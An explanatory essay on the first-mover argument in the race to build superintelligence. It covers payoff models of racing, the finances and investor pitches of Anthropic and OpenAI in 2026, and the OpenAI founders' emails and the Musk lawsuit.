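# Money, Power and the First-Mover Argument in the Race to Superintelligence

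## The first-mover argument and its terms

The first-mover argument is a common explanation of why companies and governments are hurrying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every cognitive task. According to the argument, whoever builds such a system first will capture most of its value, so nobody with a real chance of winning can risk coming second. Some executives and officials use the argument to defend moving fast. Many of their critics agree that it describes what is happening, but expect the result to be a disaster.

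The argument has five steps:

1. Superintelligence would be worth a great deal to whoever controlled it.
2. The first to build it would keep most of that worth.
3. Companies and states want that prize, or fear a rival having it.
4. Moving faster raises a competitor's chance of being first.
5. So they race, and accept more risk than any of them would accept alone.

The prediction in step 5 depends on what the competitors believe, and they may be wrong. A government that mistakenly expects the winner to take everything will race just as hard as one that has it right. But racing is justified only if the first two steps are true and the race leaves the racer better off after its rivals have responded.

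Each step therefore needs different evidence. Company valuations and revenue forecasts show how large a prize investors expect (step 1), and leaders' own statements show whether they want it or fear someone else having it (step 3). The claim that the first builder keeps most of the value (step 2) needs the most support, because a technical lead has to last long enough to matter and then turn into market dominance or power over other states. Market shares, military analysis and measurements of the gap between leading and following models all bear on that claim. Contest theory and experiments test whether people hurry when the winner gets much more than the runner-up (steps 4 and 5), and AI companies' safety practices show how hurrying affects safety. Past technology races bear on nearly the whole argument, since historians know who won and what the winners got.

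"First mover" is also ambiguous. It may mean a company, a state or a small group inside either one, and their interests can conflict. A company might finish first and then have its government take over the project. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Katja Grace describes another possibility, in which the maker sells versions of its system to many organizations and the AI becomes enormously powerful in total while no single owner does. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a superintelligence that gave the United States dominance over other states would also give the small group running it unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could contain. Most Americans could then be worse off even though their country had won the race.

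### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, though definitions vary. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, similarly defines it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Superintelligence means AI that goes well beyond AGI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) defines superintelligence in much the same way but concedes that there is no agreed definition.

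The difference between AGI and superintelligence affects who gains. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might profit from AGI mainly by spreading it through its economy, in which case finishing first would matter less. They think superintelligence could give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but only if the jump in capability were sudden and large enough to undermine nuclear deterrence.

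First-mover advantage is the extra gain an actor gets from arriving first rather than second. Abraham and colleagues list influence over standards, access to new markets, geopolitical leverage and military strength among its possible sources. The advantage can also be negative, if followers copy the pioneer's discoveries for much less than the pioneer spent making them. In a winner-take-most outcome, the leader gets most of the total gain and the others share the rest.

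In models of races, the prize gap is the difference between what the first and second finishers get. It is easy to confuse with the size of the prize. A technology worth 100 to the winner and 95 to the runner-up has a gap of only 5, so it gives little reason to hurry past a rival. One worth 20 to the winner and nothing to anyone else has a gap of 20, so it gives much more reason to hurry, even though the prize is smaller.

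### How the argument developed

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that a capable enough machine would improve on itself. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought such a machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, and added the proviso that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. The essay is urgent, and opens by making human survival depend on building the machine early. That opening mentions no rival, though, and presents the benefit as humanity's.

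Bostrom's 2014 book supplied the rival term, "decisive strategic advantage", which means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Whether a project gains this advantage depends largely on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. In the historical cases that Grace summarizes from the book, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. A follower six months behind is still in contention if the takeoff lasts a decade, but if it lasts a few weeks, the leader reaches superintelligence before the follower begins the climb. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who wrote a dissent for Grace's guide, thought such an abrupt jump was unlikely because new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them.

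Other writers analysed the race itself. Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that skimp on safety to win. In a 2020 paper on the race for AGI, Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri treated it as an all-pay contest, in which every entrant bears its own research costs and only the winner gets the prize. Weak teams do better to stay out of such a contest, so Naudé and Dimitri expected the number of serious competitors to remain small.

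Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the first-mover argument for states in 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, uses the Gulf War of 1991 as its model. A coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people, while an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. Aschenbrenner reasons that if superintelligent systems could do decades of military research in a few years, a lead of one to three years might give a similar advantage, and a lead of months might be enough in a fast intelligence explosion. He agrees with many critics of racing that a close race would be extremely dangerous. His proposed remedy is a lead wide enough that the leader can use part of it for safety. A two-year lead would leave time to slow down at a critical moment, which a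 two-month lead would not.

Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, credits *Situational Awareness* and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, with making this argument prominent, but objects that its supporters conflate four claims: that an AI that gives a superpower a decisive advantage is possible, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the expense, and that racing for it is still the best policy after China and others have reacted. A reader can accept the first three and reject the last. Katzke and Futerman grant the military premise for the sake of argument, but reply that if superintelligence would leave a rival defenceless, that rival has good reason to attack the project before it finishes.

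### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Much of the disagreement about step 5 is about what each side would do if it could trust the other to hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, even though both sides would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, holding back is better if the rival holds back, and racing is better if the rival races. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. Both games have an equilibrium in which both sides race, but the coordination game also has one in which both hold back, and the difficulty is reaching it.

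Abraham and colleagues show how the same race can be either. In their model, exactly one of two countries reaches AGI first and receives a first prize. The other receives a smaller prize from adopting the technology later. If both hold back or both race, each has an even chance of winning. A country that races alone has a better than even chance. But if either country races, both suffer a harm, which represents the danger of AGI built in a hurry.

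Suppose the first prize is 10, the second prize is 2, and racing alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent. With a shared cost of 1, the expected payoffs (Country 1's first) form a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| Country 1 races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

Raise the shared cost to 3 and the result is a coordination game:

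| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 holds back | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| Country 1 races | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

In the first table, Country 1 gains by racing whether or not its rival does. In the second, racing against a rival that holds back brings 5 instead of 6, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back has no reason to race. If the rival races, Country 1 still does better by racing, with 3 instead of 1, because the rival has already put both countries in danger and slowing down would only give away the lead. This last result assumes that a second racer doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If it did, holding back could be the better choice even against a rival that races.

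Racing alone adds 25 percentage points to the chance of winning the larger prize. That prize is worth 8 more than the smaller one, so the added chance is worth 2, and racing alone makes sense only if the shared cost is less than 2. The total size of the prizes doesn't affect this. Adding 100 to both prizes still leaves the first table a prisoner's dilemma. If the original total of 12 is divided into 7 and 5, the dilemma disappears, because racing alone then gains only 0.5, less than the shared cost of 1.

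"Holding back" in this model still means building AGI, but at a safer pace. In *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, it means that nobody builds superintelligence. If that outcome is valued at zero, racing against a rival that has stopped is better than stopping only if (1 − q)W is greater than qD, where W is the gain from winning safely, D is the size of the loss from an AI catastrophe, and q is the chance that the winner's system causes one. This means q must be below W/(W + D). Someone who thinks catastrophe is exactly as bad as winning is good should race at any risk under 50 percent. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, the threshold drops to 10 percent. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more for an AI takeover.

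That formula leaves out the harm of losing to a rival, because nobody loses if both stop. But the harm matters again as soon as either side doubts that the other will stop. A country that stops while its rival carries on gives up its own chance of winning, and the wider the prize gap, the surer it has to be of the other's good faith. One reader of the post pointed out a different problem: individuals make these decisions. A leader who hopes superintelligence will defeat ageing in time may see a quick win as the difference between dying and living more or less forever, which makes W far larger for the leader than for the country.

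### Who is racing in December 2026

The leading American competitors are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg's Meta is also competing. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Amodei of Anthropic called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the most capable systems so that safety research can catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon backed the idea. The obstacle, as the two economists describe it, is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

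In China, Alibaba has the most explicit plan for superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap with more than $53 billion of investment, according to Roussel and colleagues. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, has released open-weight models, whose parameters are published, so anyone with enough hardware can run them.

In October 2026 President Donald Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to keep the United States in the lead in AI. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that the force's first report is due 120 days later, around the start of February 2027. The name can mislead readers of official documents, because an executive order of September 29 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", so the phrase now covers systems that already exist. Clayton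 makes the first-mover argument out of fear of not being first. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports. Trump has said he does not want to work with Xi Jinping on governing the technology.

The Chinese government's aims are less clear. As of early 2025, Mateusz found no clear statement from the Communist Party on whether it wanted world-dominating AI. The Party wanted China to lead in AI, but it seemed mostly interested in particular applications, and AI was one of many priorities. That evidence is nearly two years old. If it still holds, supporters of an American race may be responding to a Chinese effort that doesn't exist in the form they fear, and Mateusz worries that a crash programme in the United States could bring it about.

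## Money: what companies and investors expect from being first

The simplest reason for companies to race is expected profit, the profit from winning multiplied by the chance of winning. If the profit is large enough, even a small chance can justify enormous spending. Suppose the first company to build superintelligence will earn $10 trillion, everyone else will earn nothing, and one company has a 5 percent chance of being first. On average, that chance is worth $500 billion. Investors who can afford to lose the money could reasonably put in anything up to that amount, even though they would lose it all 19 times out of 20.

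Now suppose another $100 billion of computing power would raise the company's chance of finishing first from 5 to 7 percent. Two percent of $10 trillion is $200 billion, so the purchase is worth making. But if the runner-up would earn $8 trillion, and the extra computing power would only turn some second places into firsts, the company gains 2 percent of the $2 trillion difference. That is $40 billion, less than the purchase costs, so it isn't worth making.

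Investors' calculations leave out most of the harm a rushed project might do. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so an AI catastrophe would cost them no more, as shareholders, than losing to a rival. Investment models also leave out the possibility that the catastrophe kills them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that Anthropic has warned investors that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover. Other people would bear the losses that neither shareholders nor insurers covered.

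### What companies have told investors

Anthropic put the first-mover argument to investors very directly in 2023, when it hoped to raise $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion on a model ten times as powerful as any then available, and thought such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy. AIwire's *AI Startup Anthropic Pursues $5B Investment for OpenAI Showdown* (2023), which draws on documents that TechCrunch obtained, quotes Anthropic's prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". (In autumn 2026, open-weight models were only about four months behind.)

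The pitch shows what Anthropic thought would persuade investors. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic fully believed it, because a company raising money has good reason to exaggerate both the prize and the urgency. Investors are more likely to put money in now if they think they will soon lose the chance.

An American company has to file a prospectus before selling shares to the public, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them, so companies list almost anything that might go wrong. Risk factors take up nearly a third of the 335 pages in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies public offerings, says such sprawling lists are common. Warnings in a prospectus, like boasts in a pitch, are therefore weak evidence of what a company expects.

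Even so, Anthropic now warns that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. This is close to the opposite of what the company told investors in 2023. It also warns that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them.

The sales pitch still includes the large prize, though. A Reuters analysis published in The Straits Times, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, found Anthropic offering "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks the company's core plan is to have its AI systems build better ones, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). This is one commentator's reading of a very long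 document, but if it is right, Anthropic has told its shareholders that the business depends on something like the intelligence explosion that Good described in 1966.

AI companies also have a more ordinary reason to hurry, because each model earns most of its money soon after release. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that a frontier model loses its value within months, when a newer one appears, so its developer has very little time to earn back what it spent. In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products* (2026), Cory Doctorow calls this a "Red Queen's race", after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. An investor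 who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would still want the next model out quickly, so haste by itself is not evidence that AI companies expect a winner-take-most outcome.

### Revenue, value and spending

Anthropic and OpenAI are the easiest companies to compare because AI is nearly all they sell. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) gives both companies' results for the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has been trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI revoit ses chiffres à la hausse* (2026). Anthropic's valuation comes from the stock market, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* reported on November 24. OpenAI's computing commitments, taken from Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026), are the least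 certain figure in the table.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Value of the company | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion (sought) |
| Computing commitments | $417 billion firm, about $800 billion in all | $750 billion through 2030 |

Other competitors can pay for AI with money from older businesses. Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026) reports that SpaceX, which owns xAI, was worth $1.77 trillion when it went public in June. That valuation also covers its rockets and satellites. At the start of 2026, Google's parent Alphabet forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and Meta forecast $115 billion to $135 billion. Even these companies have begun looking for outside money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO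 filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that Meta wants to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares and that SpaceX has signed a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers.

The valuations don't show how large a prize investors expect. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic was valued at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months, so its shareholders clearly expect a great deal of growth. But its revenue in October was already running at $81 billion a year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic slides 9.1% to shrink IPO gain as AI trade unravels*. If investors eventually value Anthropic at five times its sales, as they might a mature company, it would need $300 billion of revenue a year to justify the November price. That is less than four times the October rate, and wouldn't obviously require superintelligence. A 15 percent chance of the $10 trillion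 prize in the earlier example would also be worth $1.5 trillion. A share price averages over all the futures investors can imagine, so we can't tell from the price alone which of these explanations is right.

Spending commitments are better evidence because they cost money. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $110 billion to Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business by 2029. At full capacity, the SpaceX agreement alone costs about $3.1 billion a month, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue at the October rate. Whatever Anthropic believed when it signed, it now needs fast-growing sales to pay these bills, and a long pause in releasing new models would put those sales at risk.

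The same contracts complicate the idea of a race with one winner. SpaceX competes with Anthropic but also earns money when Anthropic expands. Google is Anthropic's competitor, shareholder, supplier and reseller. If Anthropic finished first, both companies would share in the gains, so the difference between winning and losing to Anthropic is smaller for them than their rivalry over chatbots suggests.

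### Spending too little or too much

Some executives say that investing too little is a bigger risk than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, who runs Alphabet, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was far greater, partly because the company could find other uses for spare data centers. Mark Zuckerberg said on the *Access* podcast in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that Meta would be taking a bigger risk if it built too slowly and superintelligence arrived early.

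Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has sounded more cautious about spending. "I think I'd rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center," he said in a December 2025 interview that Fortune (2026) later quoted. He also told Fortune that some competitors seemed to be trying to buy so many data centers that they would end up with too much debt.

The difference may have more to do with the companies' finances than with their leaders' beliefs about superintelligence. Alphabet and Meta have advertising income to absorb a mistake. Anthropic had none, so a large enough overestimate of demand could have ruined it. But it didn't stay cautious for long. It made its $417 billion of firm commitments from late 2025 onwards, around the time of Amodei's remarks or after them. As its revenue grew, Anthropic apparently came to see having too little computing power as a greater danger than having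 too much.

### Attempts to limit the profit motive

OpenAI once used a cap on returns to limit the incentive created by a vast prize. When it began taking outside investment in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In principle, this removes the extreme payoffs that make investors willing to accept long odds.

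The cap was weaker than it looks because the maximum payout grew with the investment. Investors who put $10 billion into the company in the earlier example could collect at most $1 trillion of the $10 trillion prize. At the same multiple, investors who put in $100 billion could collect all of it, though OpenAI did expect to offer later investors lower multiples. The cap also left the nonprofit with a reason to win, since an organization that plans to spend the money on humanity may want it as much as investors do.

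OpenAI dropped the cap on profits in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the company and the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff that May that a cap made sense when a single AGI project looked likely to dominate, but less so in a world with many good AGI companies. OpenAI also had a more immediate incentive to restructure, because SoftBank, one of its largest backers, had made part of its investment conditional on the change.

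Anthropic never capped profits. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose most of the board. The seven founders hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote but doesn't let them choose the trust's directors. According to Mowshowitz, however, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

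Under this arrangement, outside shareholders can't vote out the people in charge for slowing down and giving up some of the prize, though the prize is no smaller. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow its frontier work alone and wants the rest of the industry to slow down with it. If so, fear of rivals constrains the company more than investors' demands do, and corporate law can't do much about that fear.

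A windfall clause would shrink the prize for being first. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies make a binding promise to give away a share of any profits that amounted to a noticeable fraction of the world's economic output. They argued that companies might sign because the promise would probably never cost them anything. That argument works for a company that considers such profits unlikely, but one spending hundreds of billions of dollars to win them would expect the clause to be expensive. If the clause took half of the $10 trillion prize, the two extra percentage points in the earlier example would be worth only $100 billion, which is what they cost, so the company would have no reason to buy them. The clause would therefore do the most good at the companies with the strongest reason to refuse it. No leading AI company appears to have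 signed one.

### Staff and shareholders

Many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown own shares in their companies. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million, but an adjusted profit of $1.6 billion excluding share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity, which together came to about $2.3 billion. The terms of its public offering let some employees sell part of their holdings from the first day of trading, and more after each earnings announcement. An engineer with most of their savings in the company has a personal reason to worry about a bad quarter. But Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that employees who joined because of its safety mission might leave if they thought it was abandoning that mission, so staff can press for a slowdown as well as against one.

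Anthropic's founders are each worth more than $20 billion, and all have pledged to give away 80 percent of their stakes, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. Another billion dollars would probably change little for any of them personally. But they have kept control of most shareholder votes, which suggests that they care more about influencing what the company does than about the money.

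AI companies also compete to raise capital first. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that some analysts argued the first AI company to go public could gain a decisive advantage, because investors might not have the appetite for two such large offerings at once. Anthropic went public first, in November 2026, and raised about $120 billion, including $26 billion from a private sale of shares alongside the offering. OpenAI doesn't plan to list before 2027. This first-mover advantage doesn't depend on superintelligence, though it would help pay for the attempt to build it.

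### Losses and the autumn sell-off

Anthropic lost $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, but most of it was an accounting effect. Notes that their holders could convert into shares accounted for $72.4 billion of the loss. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a cost. Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash, which counts against Doctorow's claim, made a month before the prospectus came out, that AI companies lose more money with every new customer.

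OpenAI's losses are harder to dismiss. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). It now expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, up from its first forecast of $25 billion, and another $40 billion in 2027. It also expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (CNA, 2026). OpenAI had more than $100 billion in the bank at the end of September, so it isn't about to run out. But it had to lower its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and had reportedly found only about $15 billion.

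Public investors became more doubtful during the autumn. In August, some of Anthropic's backers hoped for a valuation of $2 trillion or more. By late October, after the company's quarterly growth had slowed from 145 to 45 percent, expectations had fallen to around $1.5 trillion. Anthropic sold shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on November 19, briefly valuing the company at $2 trillion. Five days later they were trading at $82.78.

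The sell-off is weak evidence about whether superintelligence would reward its first builder. The whole market was falling and interest rates were rising. *Anthropic pares IPO gains as shares slide 5% in after-hours trading* (Mascarenhas, Reinicke and Cha) also points to investors' worries about the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and about new regulation after the midterm elections. Even at the lower price, Anthropic was worth about eight times its valuation of a little over a year earlier, which *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives as $183 billion. But the sell-off made new money harder to raise, which could slow the race even if everyone still wanted to win it.

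### Whether AI could succeed and its leaders fail

The economics writer Noah Smith raised a different doubt in *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?* (2026). Yahoo led early on the internet, and BlackBerry and Nokia in mobile phones, but those industries did very well without them. When Smith asked current and former OpenAI staff about worries over the company's costs and competition, they answered that none of it mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first.

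Smith calls this Pascal's Wager, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God. The problem with such arguments is that a large enough prize can justify almost any investment. If the 5 percent chance in the earlier example falls to 0.5 percent and the prize rises to $100 trillion, the expected value is still $500 billion, and nobody can measure either number well enough to dispute it. Smith thinks the argument also requires a jump to superintelligence so sudden that even a one-day lead would decide the outcome, and doubts that Nvidia, Amazon or Microsoft are investing on that basis.

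Events since January have partly supported Smith. OpenAI released the first chatbot to reach a mass audience, but less than four years later Anthropic was earning about 70 percent more revenue than OpenAI. The staff members Smith spoke to could reply that the race isn't over and that revenue before the end hardly counts. That reply is consistent, but it means that no commercial setback short of bankruptcy could prove them wrong.

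Even a company that finished first might not keep the profits. Hindustan Times' *AI wars*, an opinion piece, argues that the companies' bets on superintelligence could lose either way. They will have wasted enormous sums if the technology disappoints, and if it works, Washington may decide it is too powerful to leave in private hands. An even chance of a government takeover without compensation would halve the expected value of the $10 trillion prize and cut what investors could justify spending from $500 billion to $250 billion.

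## Power and influence: who wants to be first, and who fears a rival

A company that expected a government to take its profits might still want to build superintelligence first. Its leaders might want power over other people, or they might want to shape how the technology turns out, for example by making it safer or sharing its benefits widely. Or they might mainly want to keep it away from someone else. Governments can have the same motives.

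When a feared rival is close behind, each of these motives is a reason to hurry, so the fact that someone is racing reveals little about why. The motives lead to different behaviour only if the rival drops out or becomes trusted:

| Motive | If the rival drops out | If the rival becomes trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Power over others | Keeps building and keeps control | Keeps competing, because the rival would still hold the power |
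| Shaping the technology | Keeps building, but takes more time over safety | Lets the rival go first, or joins it |
| Denying it to a rival | Has no reason left to build | Has no reason left to build |

Most people have more than one motive, and rivals rarely drop out, but we can also learn about people's motives from how they react to limits on their own control. Someone who only wants to keep superintelligence from a tyrant should welcome rules that stop anybody from controlling it alone, while someone who wants power will resist them. People who want to shape the technology are harder to classify, because those who trust nobody else's judgement may fight for control as hard as someone who simply likes power.

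### The OpenAI founders' emails

OpenAI began as an attempt to get ahead of Google, which owned DeepMind, Demis Hassabis's AI laboratory. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't stop itself from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives*, a collection that came out through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

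In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that its victory would be very bad because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he wrote that he and the others had created OpenAI because no one company or person should control AI. He also thought it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them, a rule that will sometimes lead people to race against a threat that doesn't exist.

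The founders' first plan for sharing power would have shared it among only a few people. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power, and began negotiating over a company that could raise the money. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own more than half the shares, according to OpenAI (2024), which published emails from the talks to rebut his lawsuit. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to perhaps 16 people, and wanted to keep about a quarter of the influence, the least he was comfortable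 with.

Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, doubted that Musk would ever give up control. In September 2017 they told him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", so they thought it would be a mistake to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk broke off the talks nine minutes later.

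OpenAI chose which emails to publish, and this one supports its case. But Sutskever and Brockman were almost as critical of Altman and themselves. They asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and how AGI was connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk about control earlier because they were thinking about the value of their own shares. Brockman's private notes from that month, quoted in Fortune (2026), include the question "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

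The founders wrote all this in private, years before the lawsuit, so their fear of a rival controlling AGI was probably sincere. However, Altman was also seeking money from Musk when he wrote the first emails. Despite his fear, Musk didn't want a company that nobody controlled. He seems to have thought that the danger was the wrong person having control, and that he himself could be trusted with it.

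### The trial

Musk sued Altman and Brockman, accusing them of betraying the charity he had helped fund, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reported that each side accused the other of wanting control. Musk testified that he had wanted a counterweight to Google, and that he could have made OpenAI an ordinary company from the start but chose a nonprofit for the public good. Before the jury came in one day, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers remarked that Musk, despite the risks he described, was building a company in exactly the same business.

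Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no one person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. By his account, when they asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, Musk suggested that it might pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Altman also testified that Musk told them he wanted control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract saying so (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026).

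The jury also heard damaging evidence about Altman. Helen Toner, a former director of OpenAI, said the board had dismissed him in 2023 over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to its oversight. Sutskever confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court that he was honest and trustworthy. He had returned to his job soon after the dismissal, and Toner had lost her seat. OpenAI's nonprofit board was supposed to keep any one person from ending up in control, but its attempt to remove the chief executive failed.

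The jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal. Goldman (2026) points out in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The trial therefore produced much sworn testimony about the founders' motives, but no ruling on who was telling the truth.

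OpenAI's later conduct is also some evidence that its leaders wanted power. When it released ChatGPT in late 2022, it looked far ahead of Google, the rival it had set out to beat. If denying AGI to Google had been its only purpose, it could have slowed down, but it sped up. This isn't proof, because by then it also had investors to satisfy and new competitors to worry about. But a new rival can always replace an old one as the reason to race. In July 2017, Musk had sent his colleagues an article about China's plans for AI and suggested that they were another reason to change course. Brockman agreed completely, and proposed a for-profit company followed at some point by a government project. By December 2024, OpenAI was arguing that it was critical for the United States to remain the world leader in AI.

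### "Someone will build it anyway, so better us"

In his first email to Musk, Altman made an argument that AI companies have relied on ever since: someone is going to build this technology whatever we do, so it had better be us. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by seven people who had left OpenAI, makes the argument openly. According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, the company starts from the premise that powerful AI will arrive whether or not safety-minded companies reach the frontier. The Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quotes a passage that describes the company's strategy as "a calculated bet" that it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

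A person can consistently believe that a technology is dangerous, that nobody can stop it, and that they should help to build it, though critics sometimes treat this as hypocrisy. But the third belief doesn't follow from the first two alone.

Suppose the leading company's system would have a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer's system would have a 10 percent chance, and the newcomer has a 30 percent chance of finishing first. If nothing else changes, the newcomer's entry lowers the overall risk from 20 to 17 percent. But an extra competitor may make everyone hurry. If hurrying adds more than 3 percentage points to each system's risk, the newcomer's entry raises the overall risk, even though the newcomer is more careful.

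Joining the race reduces the overall risk only if p(r − s) is greater than h, where p is the newcomer's chance of winning, r is the risk from the rival's system, s is the risk from the newcomer's system, and h is the risk added by speeding up the race. So the newcomer has to be safer than its rival, avoid speeding up the race by much, and stay careful once it is in front.

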